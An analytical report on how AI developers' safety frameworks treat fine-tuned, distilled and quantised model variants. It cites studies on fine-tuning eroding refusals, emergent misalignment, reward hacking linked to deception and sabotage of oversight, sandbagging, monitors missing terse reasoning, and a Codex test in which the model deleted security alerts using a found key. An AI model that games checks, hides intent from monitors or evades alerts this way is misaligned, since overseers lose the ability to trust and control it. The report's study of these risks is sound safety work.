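The fourth update triggers an assessment, and the count then starts again from that model. A 2-times trigger would have required an assessment at the second update, and a 6-times trigger at the fifth. In general, if each update multiplies effective compute by r and the trigger is T, the first assessment is due at update n, where n is the smallest whole number for which rⁿ is at least T.

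Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy compared each model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed, so small steps couldn't avoid the trigger indefinitely. Its six-month rule would sometimes have applied first. If these updates came out every two months, the third would arrive six months after the assessment and need testing, even though it had reached only 3.4 times the reference model's level.

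Even with this reference, the company can release three updates without a comprehensive assessment, the last of them at 3.4 times the model it tested. The original assessment therefore has to show that a model 3.4 times further along would also be safe. Otherwise, the trigger is too wide. Version 2.2 dealt with this by asking assessors to forecast how much test results would rise before the next round because of further training and better techniques. Anthropic described those forecasts as informal and expected to improve them.

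The margin also has to allow for the size of each update. The fourth update goes from 3.4 to 5.1, so the first model the company tests is well past 4. If each update is a step up by a factor of 1.5, the one that triggers the test could reach just under 6 times the reference. The buffer that Anthropic dropped in 2024 would have been just large enough to cover that, with no room for gains from better prompting or tools. A company that makes larger jumps between releases needs a wider margin or a test partway through training.

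Anthropic has changed which models it compares a new model with since version 2.2. In version 3.0, it compared a new public model with those in the most recent Risk Report. That reference stayed fixed until the next report, so several small updates in between could add up to a significant one. In version 3.4, it compares the new model with all those whose risks it has analysed in a Risk Report, system card or other public document. This change probably came with version 3.3 in May 2026, which Anthropic says "refines" its approach to analyses between reports.

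The wider reference avoids repeated analyses. If Anthropic has just published a thorough analysis of a strong model, a slightly weaker one released a month later doesn't need its own. But the reference can now move with every release that comes with a published analysis. Suppose the company in the example publishes a system card for each of its four updates, and each card argues that the update is only a little more capable than the model before it. Every card could be right, and no update would be significantly more capable than the last model analysed, but the fourth card's argument would depend on tests of a model that is 5.1 times behind.

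This won't happen if each system card reports new tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's Risk Reports should also limit it, because they require evaluation results for each model they cover, though it is unclear how much evidence similar models can share. It would be simpler to count from the last fully tested model, as version 2.2 did, and ignore any analysis that relied on an earlier model's results.

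The wording also leaves some doubt about which models can serve as references. Anthropic includes those for which it has analysed risks related to chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment "or" automated research. Read literally, this wording lets a model serve as a reference after an analysis of only one of these risks. A company could then use a model it had studied only for misalignment to argue that a new variant was no more capable, even though nobody had tested the older model on biology. A better rule would use a separate reference model for each risk.

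### Worse on average, better at cyberattack

Fine-tuning often improves some abilities while weakening others, as when InstructGPT got worse at translation. A single overall score can hide such a change. In the second invented example, a company compares its flagship model with a version tuned for programming. Each test is scored out of 100, and the company has decided in advance to treat a cyberattack score of 50 as a sign that a model may be near the High threshold.

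| Test | Flagship | Programming version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70 | 62 |
| Chemistry | 70 | 63 |
| AI research | 60 | 58 |
| Cyberattack | 40 | 52 |
| Average | 60 | 58.75 |

The programming version's cyberattack score has risen by 12 points and passed the company's warning level. A test based on the average score would miss this increase, because the version is slightly worse on average. Its weaker chemistry doesn't make it any less useful to someone trying to break into a hospital's network.

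Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy could have missed this. Anthropic planned to calculate effective compute from a weighted combination of datasets, including coding and science, so a loss in science could cancel out a gain in coding. The result would have depended on the weights. In the example, giving cyberattack three-quarters of the weight and splitting the rest equally among the other tests would raise the overall score from about 46.7 to 54.3. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by applying the 4-times rule to each area separately, which the policy's reference to "risk-relevant domains" could be read to allow. Anthropic also described effective compute as a fairly new idea that it might replace.

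OpenAI's 2023 beta handled the problem better. Its commitments applied when any one category of risk became more severe because, OpenAI said, capabilities in different areas don't necessarily improve at the same rate. Each category also had four levels. In cyberattack, a model moved from Low to Medium if it made skilled operators substantially more productive, for example by saving them more than half their time on tasks such as turning a known flaw into a working attack. A version built for programming could easily have reached Medium without coming near High.

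Version 2 keeps the separate categories but drops the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in how it ran the framework. The first formal level is now High. This removes some paperwork, but a variant can now become considerably more useful to attackers without changing level. The indicative thresholds could catch that increase earlier if OpenAI sets them low enough and runs the tests.

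Anthropic's current phrase, "significantly more capable", is hard to apply to a model with mixed results because it could refer to overall ability or to ability in one dangerous area. The second reading makes more sense in a document about specific threats, since the extra analysis is meant to update what Anthropic has published about them. On either reading, the new model has to surpass all the models already analysed. If the company in the example had previously analysed a specialist security model with a cyberattack score of 80, the programming version's score of 52 wouldn't count as an advance.

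Using a specialist model's earlier assessment to cover a new programming version would be a mistake if only vetted customers could use the specialist model but anyone could use the programming version. The earlier assessment might rely on vetting to keep attackers away, and the new release wouldn't have that protection. The reference model therefore needs similar access rules and safeguards to the variant, or the company must assess those differences separately.

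### Measuring a model to find out whether to measure it

A company can't be sure how much a variant's capability has changed until it tests the variant, which is a problem for all of these rules, as it is for OpenAI's word "unexpectedly".

The usual solution is to split the testing into a light stage and a more intensive one. Under version 2.2, Anthropic used automated tests in a preliminary assessment to decide which models needed the comprehensive one. OpenAI's current framework similarly separates automated tests from slower expert work, and a model that stays below the indicative thresholds may need no further testing.

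But OpenAI promises the automated tests only for models its framework already covers, so an update that nobody expects to be dangerous may never get them. The company could close this gap by running the tests on every variant it intends to release and using the results to decide which ones need more attention. It would then have to judge how much a model had changed only when deciding whether to do the slow and costly work, and it would already have the test scores by then.

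A rough calculation with invented figures illustrates how much work this could save the experts. Suppose a company makes 200 variants a year and 4 of them have reached a dangerous level without anyone realising. The automated tests catch 90% of the dangerous variants and wrongly flag 5% of the others. On average, they would flag 3.6 dangerous variants and 9.8 harmless ones, so the experts would have about 13 models to study instead of 200. The tests would miss 0.4 dangerous variants a year, or one every two and a half years. Lowering the warning scores would catch more dangerous variants but also flag more harmless ones.

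It is much less certain that real tests are this accurate. OpenAI says its automated evaluations measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. One of its biology evaluations asks about the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. A model can score well on such questions and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. The more serious error would be to miss a model that helps in a way the questions don't cover.

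A product version may also do badly on a test for reasons unrelated to its abilities. The office model has learned to write short, polite business documents. If it refuses the test questions or answers them in two sentences, its score may be well below what an attacker could get from it. OpenAI notes that the version it tests, which almost never refuses, may have to be a separate model, so screening the office product properly could require making such a copy of it. Testing the copy already made from the flagship would take less work, but that copy hasn't had the spreadsheet training whose effects the company wants to measure.

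Even well-resourced teams sometimes leave out basic steps. In its 2024 review, Anthropic said some of its evaluations hadn't used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason before it answers, or best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the models was low. A product group working to a launch deadline is probably more likely to omit such steps. Sandbagging, where a model performs differently in an evaluation from how it would in real use, can also make results misleading. OpenAI suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

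Tests that take little effort are most convincing when they show that a model lacks a simpler skill that the dangerous one requires. For example, under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would rule out both of its thresholds for automated AI research if a model couldn't carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that can't do these tasks couldn't replace a researcher. Once a model could do them, Anthropic would start testing for the full threshold.

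Automated screening becomes less useful as models improve, because more of them pass the easier test. A small model that drafts letters on a phone may fail so clearly that it needs no further testing. The office product, a nearly full-strength copy of a flagship, will probably pass any simple programming test, as its parent did. Screening is therefore likely to work well for weak variants and for large, obvious jumps. It is less reliable for versions of a strong model just below a threshold, where a small change matters most.

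For those, the company can learn more from the same tests by running them on the parent and the variant with identical prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. Some weaknesses in the tests will affect both models equally, so the difference between the scores should be more reliable than either score alone. In the office example, a rise of one or two points in the cyberattack score would suggest that the macro training had little effect. A rise of ten would justify expert testing even if the product was still below the warning level. The company would have to choose the size of increase that triggers expert testing before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could decide afterwards that any increase was too small to matter.

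### Anthropic's proposed waiting period

The size of a change may soon also matter for how developers use models internally. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development. He argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including how they test their safeguards. Among other measures, he announced that Anthropic will wait before using new models to help build the next ones.

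Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models Over* reports that Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses its "newest frontier models" to develop more powerful ones. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also proposes legislation that would extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the models as "newly trained AI" and the wait as part of an effort to prevent AI from building and improving its successors without human intervention.

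The two descriptions could affect variants very differently. A version fine-tuned last week is newly trained, but it may not be a new frontier model. If the wait applied to every newly trained version, a research team that retuned its coding assistant each week would always be using a version at least 14 days old. If it applied only to new flagships, the team could keep improving the assistant through small updates without ever having to wait. A rule between these two would need a minimum size of change and a fixed reference model to measure it against, such as the last version to complete a full waiting period.

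In either case, the wait would largely not affect the office product, because it applies to using models for AI research, not to selling them to customers. The wait would matter if the company's researchers began using the product to write code for the next flagship model.

WPXI reports that Amodei also wants a different kind of rule, which would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Such a rule depends on the level a model has reached, so a company couldn't avoid it by improving the model in small steps. The company would still have to test its variants often enough to know when one reached a threshold.

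## Whether a parent model's assessment carries over

A company that has tested a parent model will often want to use the results for variants it makes from that model. OpenAI makes this the default for some variants, in a footnote to its example about incremental updates and distilled models. If OpenAI has found that a model does not cross "a High capability threshold", versions it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

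### Which parents the footnote fits

When OpenAI published this footnote in April 2025, it applied to nearly every model the company had. OpenAI wrote in the same document that even without safeguards, its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cyberattack. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that within four months, OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, as High in biology. By November 2026, Astra and OpenAI's two Cyber models had passed High in cyberattack too. The footnote doesn't mention variants of models at or above High.

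How many current parent models the footnote still covers depends partly on how "a High capability threshold" is read, because OpenAI has one in each of its three areas. On a strict reading, the footnote excludes a model that has crossed any of them. On a looser reading, it could still cover a variant of Astra in biology if Astra is below High there. The looser reading seems better, since OpenAI sets thresholds and safeguards separately for each area. On either reading, the footnote doesn't cover cyberattack for anything made from Astra.

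The footnote clearly fits o3, which OpenAI judged to be below High in both biology and cyberattack, and gpt-oss-120b, a 2025 model whose weights anyone can download. A product group in late 2026 probably wouldn't choose to start from either, so the footnote now applies mainly to older and smaller parent models. OpenAI may also drop the footnote when it replaces the framework.

"Additional safety measures" could mean further tests or only further protections. OpenAI attached the footnote to a list of deployments that need testing, so the phrase probably includes tests. If it means only protections, OpenAI would still have to run its automated tests on every covered variant, so the footnote would save it much less work.

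OpenAI says in its other framework, written for Californian and European law, that it may run lighter evaluations at certain points, such as the release of an updated model, to find out whether it needs more protections or a new report. A variant could therefore get a short check instead of a full assessment or none at all. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also gives further post-training that materially changes capability as an example of when it would redo its risk assessment.

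### The argument for relying on the parent

To use the parent's assessment for a variant, a company needs an argument like this:

1. The variant is no more dangerously capable than the parent was shown to be.
2. The parent's safeguards still work in the variant.
3. So the parent's assessment is good enough for the variant.

How much each premise matters depends on the parent's capability. If the parent is below High, OpenAI doesn't require High-level safeguards for it, so whether its assessment carries over depends almost entirely on the premise about capability. A model that can't help a novice make a pathogen isn't much more dangerous if it's willing to try. If the parent is above High, OpenAI already knows it has the dangerous ability and relies on safeguards to keep the risk down. The premise about safeguards then matters most, although the variant could still become capable enough to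 reach Critical.

This is a good reason to limit the footnote to parent models below High, whether or not OpenAI had it in mind. It also means that to justify extending the footnote to its newer models, OpenAI would need evidence that safeguards survive the change, as well as evidence about capability.

### Whether a variant can do more than its parent's tests showed

A parent model's assessment carries over most easily to a quantised copy. Rounding the weights adds no information, so a 4-bit copy is unlikely to contain more knowledge about viruses than the original.

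A distilled model is also usually less capable than its teacher, because it can learn only what the teacher's outputs contain. If a company distils its flagship model on business letters, the training text will contain very little virology. The distilled model may also miss abilities that the teacher shows only after careful prompting, because they may never appear in that text.

Wallace and colleagues tried something close to distillation with gpt-oss-120b. They trained it on successful solutions to hacking exercises from an internal precursor of o3, but it didn't improve. This is weak evidence about distillation in general, since gpt-oss had already had a lot of training and the new data was limited. It does show that training on a stronger model's successful solutions doesn't always pass on the skill behind them.

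The teacher's test results, though, set an upper bound only on what the student learned from the teacher. A student with its own pre-training may know things the teacher never taught it. If a company distils two specialist models into one student, neither specialist's assessment covers the combination. The footnote is reliable here only if the assessed parent is the main source of the student's dangerous knowledge.

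A parent model's result is harder to carry over to a fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning is meant to make a model better at something. The best evidence that the result can carry over also comes from gpt-oss. Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights, so before the release Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to train one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattack.

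The copy tuned for biology improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. On long-answer questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned copy beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. The tuned copy was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for that task.

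The tuned copy did one point better than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

Training on 264 hacking exercises hardly improved the cyberattack copy. It did slightly better on professional-level exercises, but the difference was within the margin of error. Without hints, it failed in all five simulated networks, as did the other models. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. The original model had already been trained extensively in such general skills, so the researchers weren't surprised that more security exercises made little difference.

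The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area even after this training. Because a determined effort with OpenAI's best methods did not take the model over the threshold, a product group that tunes it to write invoices almost certainly won't either.

The result doesn't extend to every parent model. Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve because their training dataset was fairly small and contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were also basic, and they didn't try adding knowledge through more pre-training. Some scores were uncertain by several percentage points.

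The effect of further training also depends on how much training the parent has already had. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made its large gain in mathematics during its first reinforcement learning, whereas gpt-oss had already had plenty. A flagship trained on programming for months may gain little from training on spreadsheet macros, but it could gain much more from its first serious training in troubleshooting laboratory work. A company should therefore check what the parent has already been trained on as well as what the product group wants to train it to do.

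The gpt-oss study also suggests a better basis for carrying results over. OpenAI's framework calls for fine-tuning during testing if OpenAI plans to release the weights, but a company could do the same with a closed flagship that its own product groups will modify. If the flagship stays below a threshold after a serious attempt to train it past that threshold, the company has evidence that its variants will too. Ordinary product tuning would then need a fresh capability assessment only if it used stronger methods or data than the test did.

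### A test result is a lower bound

The premise about capability has another problem. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as only a lower bound on a model's capability, yet the footnote relies on a finding about the parent that depends largely on such tests.

Suppose a parent model scored below the threshold in testing, and the company wants to release a variant without stronger safeguards. The variant's best possible score must also be below the threshold. The parent's test score doesn't prove this, even if the variant's best possible score is no higher than the parent's, because the parent might have reached the threshold with better prompting and tools.

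Suppose the danger threshold T is 50, and the flagship scores 40 but could have reached 48 with better tools. Going by the company's figures, a variant would have to improve by 10 points to become dangerous, but 2 points is actually enough.

The number of attempts alone can greatly change a score. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. They thought so many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Tests that allow only a few attempts could therefore underestimate what the first attacker could do much more than what the second could.

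Testing a parent model gives only a lower bound on its abilities, because testers can miss some. This may not matter much for a quantised copy. If the parent is already on sale with the same safeguards, someone who wants a missed ability can use the parent. It matters more for a fine-tuned variant, because fine-tuning can bring out an ability that testers missed, and a product group could do this by accident.

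OpenAI partly allows for this uncertainty when it assesses new models. In its framework for Californian and European law, OpenAI says that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. Under the footnote, by contrast, a variant keeps its parent's result until somebody finds a reason to doubt it. This is reasonable if the parent is far below the threshold, but if the parent is only just below it, the company should have to show that the variant is still below.

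A parent model's assessment can also become outdated. OpenAI watches for new ways of drawing out a model's abilities and reassesses its tests when necessary. If a much better agent tool appears in March, a January score may understate the flagship's abilities, and a June product assessment that relies on that score will repeat the error.

### Whether refusals survive harmless training

Some of a parent model's safeguards are in its weights, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Others are outside the model, including filters, monitoring and limits on who can use it. Fine-tuning doesn't alter a separate filter, but it can damage the safeguards in the weights even if the training data is harmless.

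In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open model from Meta, on Alpaca, a standard collection of everyday instructions and answers (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). They then gave the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst score on about 105 requests, up from 18 before fine-tuning. Llama-2 got the worst score on about 53 requests, up from 1.

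Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. With 500 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 19.7% of the requests, compared with 31.8% without them and 5.5% before any fine-tuning. Refusals of requests about malware and fraud weakened more than those in most other categories, so a test made up of other requests could have missed much of the damage.

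Newer models have the same weakness as these older ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3 on only 100 harmless Alpaca examples undid much of its safety training. Attacks then succeeded 75.4% of the time against the standard version, and 85.7% and 59.6% of the time against two specially aligned versions that had blocked every attack before fine-tuning. The models lost much less of their other skills, including answering science questions, so a product team that checked only general quality might not have noticed the damage.

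The average effect can be far smaller. In *SafeGene* (2026), which covers five model families and four tasks, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attacks from 32.2% to 39.9%. The study's method of restoring safety brought the rate down to 28.4%, slightly below the rate before fine-tuning, with almost no change in task accuracy. A company can therefore tune a model for a product without necessarily making it less safe.

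Two versions of the same parent model can differ widely in safety even when both are fine-tuned for the same field. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1, gave unsafe answers 61.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% for its parent. Another medical version of the same parent did so 4.8% of the time. A company that knew only that these models were fine-tuned for medicine could have inferred very little about their safety.

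The studies in the table used different requests and different definitions of an unsafe answer, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

| Study | Model | Harmless training | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
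| *When Safety Routing Breaks* | Llama 3, specially aligned | 100 Alpaca examples | 0% | 59.6% |
| *SafeGene* | Five model families, average | Four tasks | 32.2% | 39.9% |
| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | Llama 3.1 8B | Medical (UltraMedical) | 1.6% | 61.2% |
| *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* | Llama 3.1 8B | Medical (another version) | 1.6% | 4.8% |

Even a small fall in refusals can help a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting a dangerous answer, 20 attempts have about an 18% chance of getting at least one. At 5% per attempt, that chance rises to about 64%.

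*DataShield* (2026) offers an explanation for why harmless training weakens refusals. The fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests, but they had become more willing to comply with requests in general. This makes sense for instruction data, because nearly every example shows a helpful answer. It also fits the finding that refusals weaken faster than other skills, since the model keeps the knowledge that makes it dangerous.

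A distilled student model has its own weights, so it doesn't automatically refuse what its teacher refuses. If the training data consists entirely of completed letters and spreadsheets, it contains no examples of the teacher refusing. The student may still refuse dangerous requests because of its own earlier training, but the company can't infer this from tests of the teacher.

Quantisation should do less damage than fine-tuning, because rounding the weights doesn't reward the model for complying. But the quantised copy could comply with a request that the parent only just refuses. QLoRA's good result at 4 bits came from a test of general knowledge, which doesn't measure refusals. The company would therefore have to rerun its refusal tests on the quantised copy, which takes little effort.

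### How far to trust the refusal studies

Most of the named models in these studies are small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and most of the tests use general harmful requests rather than serious questions about weapons. A frontier developer can also mix its own safety training into a product group's fine-tuning. The percentages are therefore poor predictions for a product made from Astra.

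Safety measurements of fine-tuned models can be unreliable. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent answers to safety tests, which automated judges can't score reliably. The choice of test or judge could change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe.

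UltraMedical did far worse than its parent in the medical study above, but *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical tuning consistently improved safety. Three other medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, became less safe in that study. The two papers may have used different versions of UltraMedical, and one tested medical questions while the other tested commands to a hospital robot. Either way, a good result on one kind of request doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

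*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the tests before drawing conclusions about safety. This is good advice for researchers studying what a training method generally does. A company preparing a launch needs to know about only one set of weights, so it can test that set repeatedly without retraining it.

These weaknesses don't justify assuming that the safeguards survived. *SafeTune* (2026) found that 15 of 16 harmlessly fine-tuned models refused less than their parents on seven tests combined. The largest fall was 64.5 percentage points, and the size varied with both the model and the training data. The paper recommends measuring every version that a company deploys instead of guessing from the subject of the training. The variation between models justifies this even if the percentages are somewhat wrong.

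### Training that changes more than its subject

A variant can also become less safe without anyone asking it for something dangerous. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples with deliberately insecure answers and found that it then behaved badly in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment and found that training on bad advice about eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused it. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples per subject and tested it with 44 questions. After training on incorrect advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice about the same subjects didn't cause the problem.

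Reinforcement learning could also cause misalignment. The researchers rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers in four subjects and found significant misalignment in many cases. This matters for product groups because reinforcement learning gives the model only a score, with no examples of bad behaviour to copy.

Most product data is very different from this. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In the insecure-code experiment, it took only 200 harmless examples to remove the effect completely. A company that checks its training data for wrong answers and tests the finished model has a good chance of avoiding or fixing the problem.

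The finding on reward hacking is more relevant to the office product. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a macro that just prints the figure the checking program tests for. Models that learned to do this on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned. If the office model can pass the checks on its macros this way, training will reinforce the behavior, and the effects may extend beyond spreadsheets.

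A short behaviour test could miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes this misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. A model might answer 20 questions normally and still give an alarming answer to the next one.

Distillation may pass on unwanted behaviour even when the training data looks clean. In another 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes developed the same preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. If this also happened with more serious traits, removing suspicious text from the data wouldn't be enough to stop a student from inheriting them.

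Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is much more fragile than this suggests. Like QLoRA, LoRA trains a small set of added weights, but it doesn't need the model to be stored at 4 bits. The rank sets the size of this addition. Instead of updating the nearly 16.8 million entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 weight table directly, LoRA at rank 8 trains two thin tables with about 65,500 entries in total, or 0.4% as many.

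The researchers trained student models on 10,000 number sequences per dataset, mostly using a Qwen model with seven billion weights and a Gemma model with four billion. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They didn't see it in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended heavily on the standing instructions. At the best rank, a Qwen student trained and tested with the same instructions chose the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. When the researchers removed the instructions for the test, the figure fell to 12.9%.

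This makes subliminal learning less likely to cause problems in a distilled product, but doesn't rule it out. LoRA is a common method, and a company may use it because it is cheap. The original study also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models. The finding about instructions is more useful in practice, because a laboratory that tests a student model without its standing instructions could miss behaviour that appears as soon as customers use the product.

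Changes in a model's behaviour can also affect safeguards outside its weights. OpenAI says its monitoring depends on how reliably a monitor can spot unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that leaves this out. If an office group trains its model to reason more briefly, the same monitor might catch less. OpenAI tests for this during training and before deployment. It also relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how the model will behave. Fine-tuning a released model for a product brings back some of that uncertainty.

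### When carrying over is sound

A company can reasonably reuse a parent's capability results if the parent was below the threshold by more than the new training could plausibly add, plus a margin for abilities the tests missed. The training should also avoid the dangerous area and closely related skills. Otherwise, the company needs to have tested how much fine-tuning can raise the parent's capabilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The parent's tests should be recent enough to reflect current tools.

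Results for safeguards trained into the model's weights shouldn't carry over without new tests. The company can carry over the design of a filter or monitor, but has to confirm that the product includes that safeguard and that it works on the product's inputs.

| Variant | Capability results | Safeguard results |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Usually carry over | Rerun the refusal tests |
| Distilled student | Carry over if the assessed parent is the main source of its dangerous knowledge | Test the student from scratch |
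| Fine-tuned on unrelated work | Carry over if the parent was well below the threshold | Rerun the refusal and behaviour tests |
| Fine-tuned on a skill related to the threat | Run new tests in that area | Rerun the refusal and behaviour tests |
| Same weights with new tools | Carry over only if the parent's tests used tools at least as strong | Check refusals in the new setting and install the outside protections |

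Refusal tests require few resources, but the company needs enough test requests to detect rare failures. If a model refuses every one of n requests, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3/n. With 330 requests, the number Qi and colleagues used, a perfect result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.9%. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 requests. These should resemble what attackers would ask, and people should read a sample of the answers because automated judges can misclassify them.

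In biology, the office group in the invented example can't rely on the January assessment alone, because the flagship is already above High. The group needs to run the refusal tests on the finished product, with the product's standing instructions and access to mail and files, and put the biology filter in place. It also needs some reason to think the new training hasn't moved the model close to Critical, which is easy to give when the training is on letters and spreadsheets.

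The January cyberattack result could carry over to the product if the flagship was far below High and the product scores about the same on identical tests. If the flagship was only just below High, the office group should ask for a fresh cyberattack assessment before June.

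## Coding versions and smaller versions in the published record

OpenAI makes the models for Codex, its coding assistant, by training its general models further on programming. The first, codex-1, came out in May 2025 and was a version of o3. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and the model learned to keep running tests until its code passed. The office group in the invented example trains its model on spreadsheet macros in much the same way, so the Codex series is a good guide to what a developer tests when a product version gets better at programming.

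### From GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5, followed in September 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) is only seven pages long. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, so it gave GPT-5-Codex the same rating and safeguards and reported no new biology tests. OpenAI noted that the extra training data emphasised a human-like coding style.

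That is a good reason to expect little change in biology, but not in cyberattack, where OpenAI did run new tests. The model did significantly better on simulated network attacks and on capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a system to find hidden text. The Safety Advisory Group still judged it below High. OpenAI published no scores for either type of test, so readers can't tell how close the model came to High.

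OpenAI also reran its refusal tests. GPT-5-Codex did better than GPT-5's reasoning model on seven of 11 kinds of disallowed content. It did worse on the other four, which OpenAI attributed to noise. It scored perfectly on a set of malware requests. Harmless fine-tuning has often weakened refusals in small open models, but OpenAI had included safety training with examples of malware requests to refuse. This suggests that a developer can avoid most of the weakening by planning for it.

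Cyberattack scores then rose quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Coding training probably explains only part of this increase, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also belonged to a newer generation and OpenAI had trained it to work over millions of tokens by compressing its earlier work as it went (compaction). OpenAI rated it below High and gave the same rating to GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2, despite its "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities".

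The rating changed with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that past cyberattacks with severe consequences each needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. OpenAI uses one test for each skill, and earlier models had always fallen short on at least one.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
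|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture the flag | Solve set hacking challenges | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in web applications without seeing the source code | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out a complete attack on a simulated network | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The first two scores hardly changed, so most of the evidence for a new rating came from the simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed five that its predecessor had failed, and failed one that its predecessor had completed. OpenAI had since fixed an unintended weakness in that network, which may explain the difference.

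These results are less precise than they look, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts. The scenarios can also contain mistakes. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many alerts that it couldn't finish the attack. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and succeeded. OpenAI closed that route and recorded the scenario as a failure.

OpenAI treats passing all three tests as necessary for High but not sufficient. It said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

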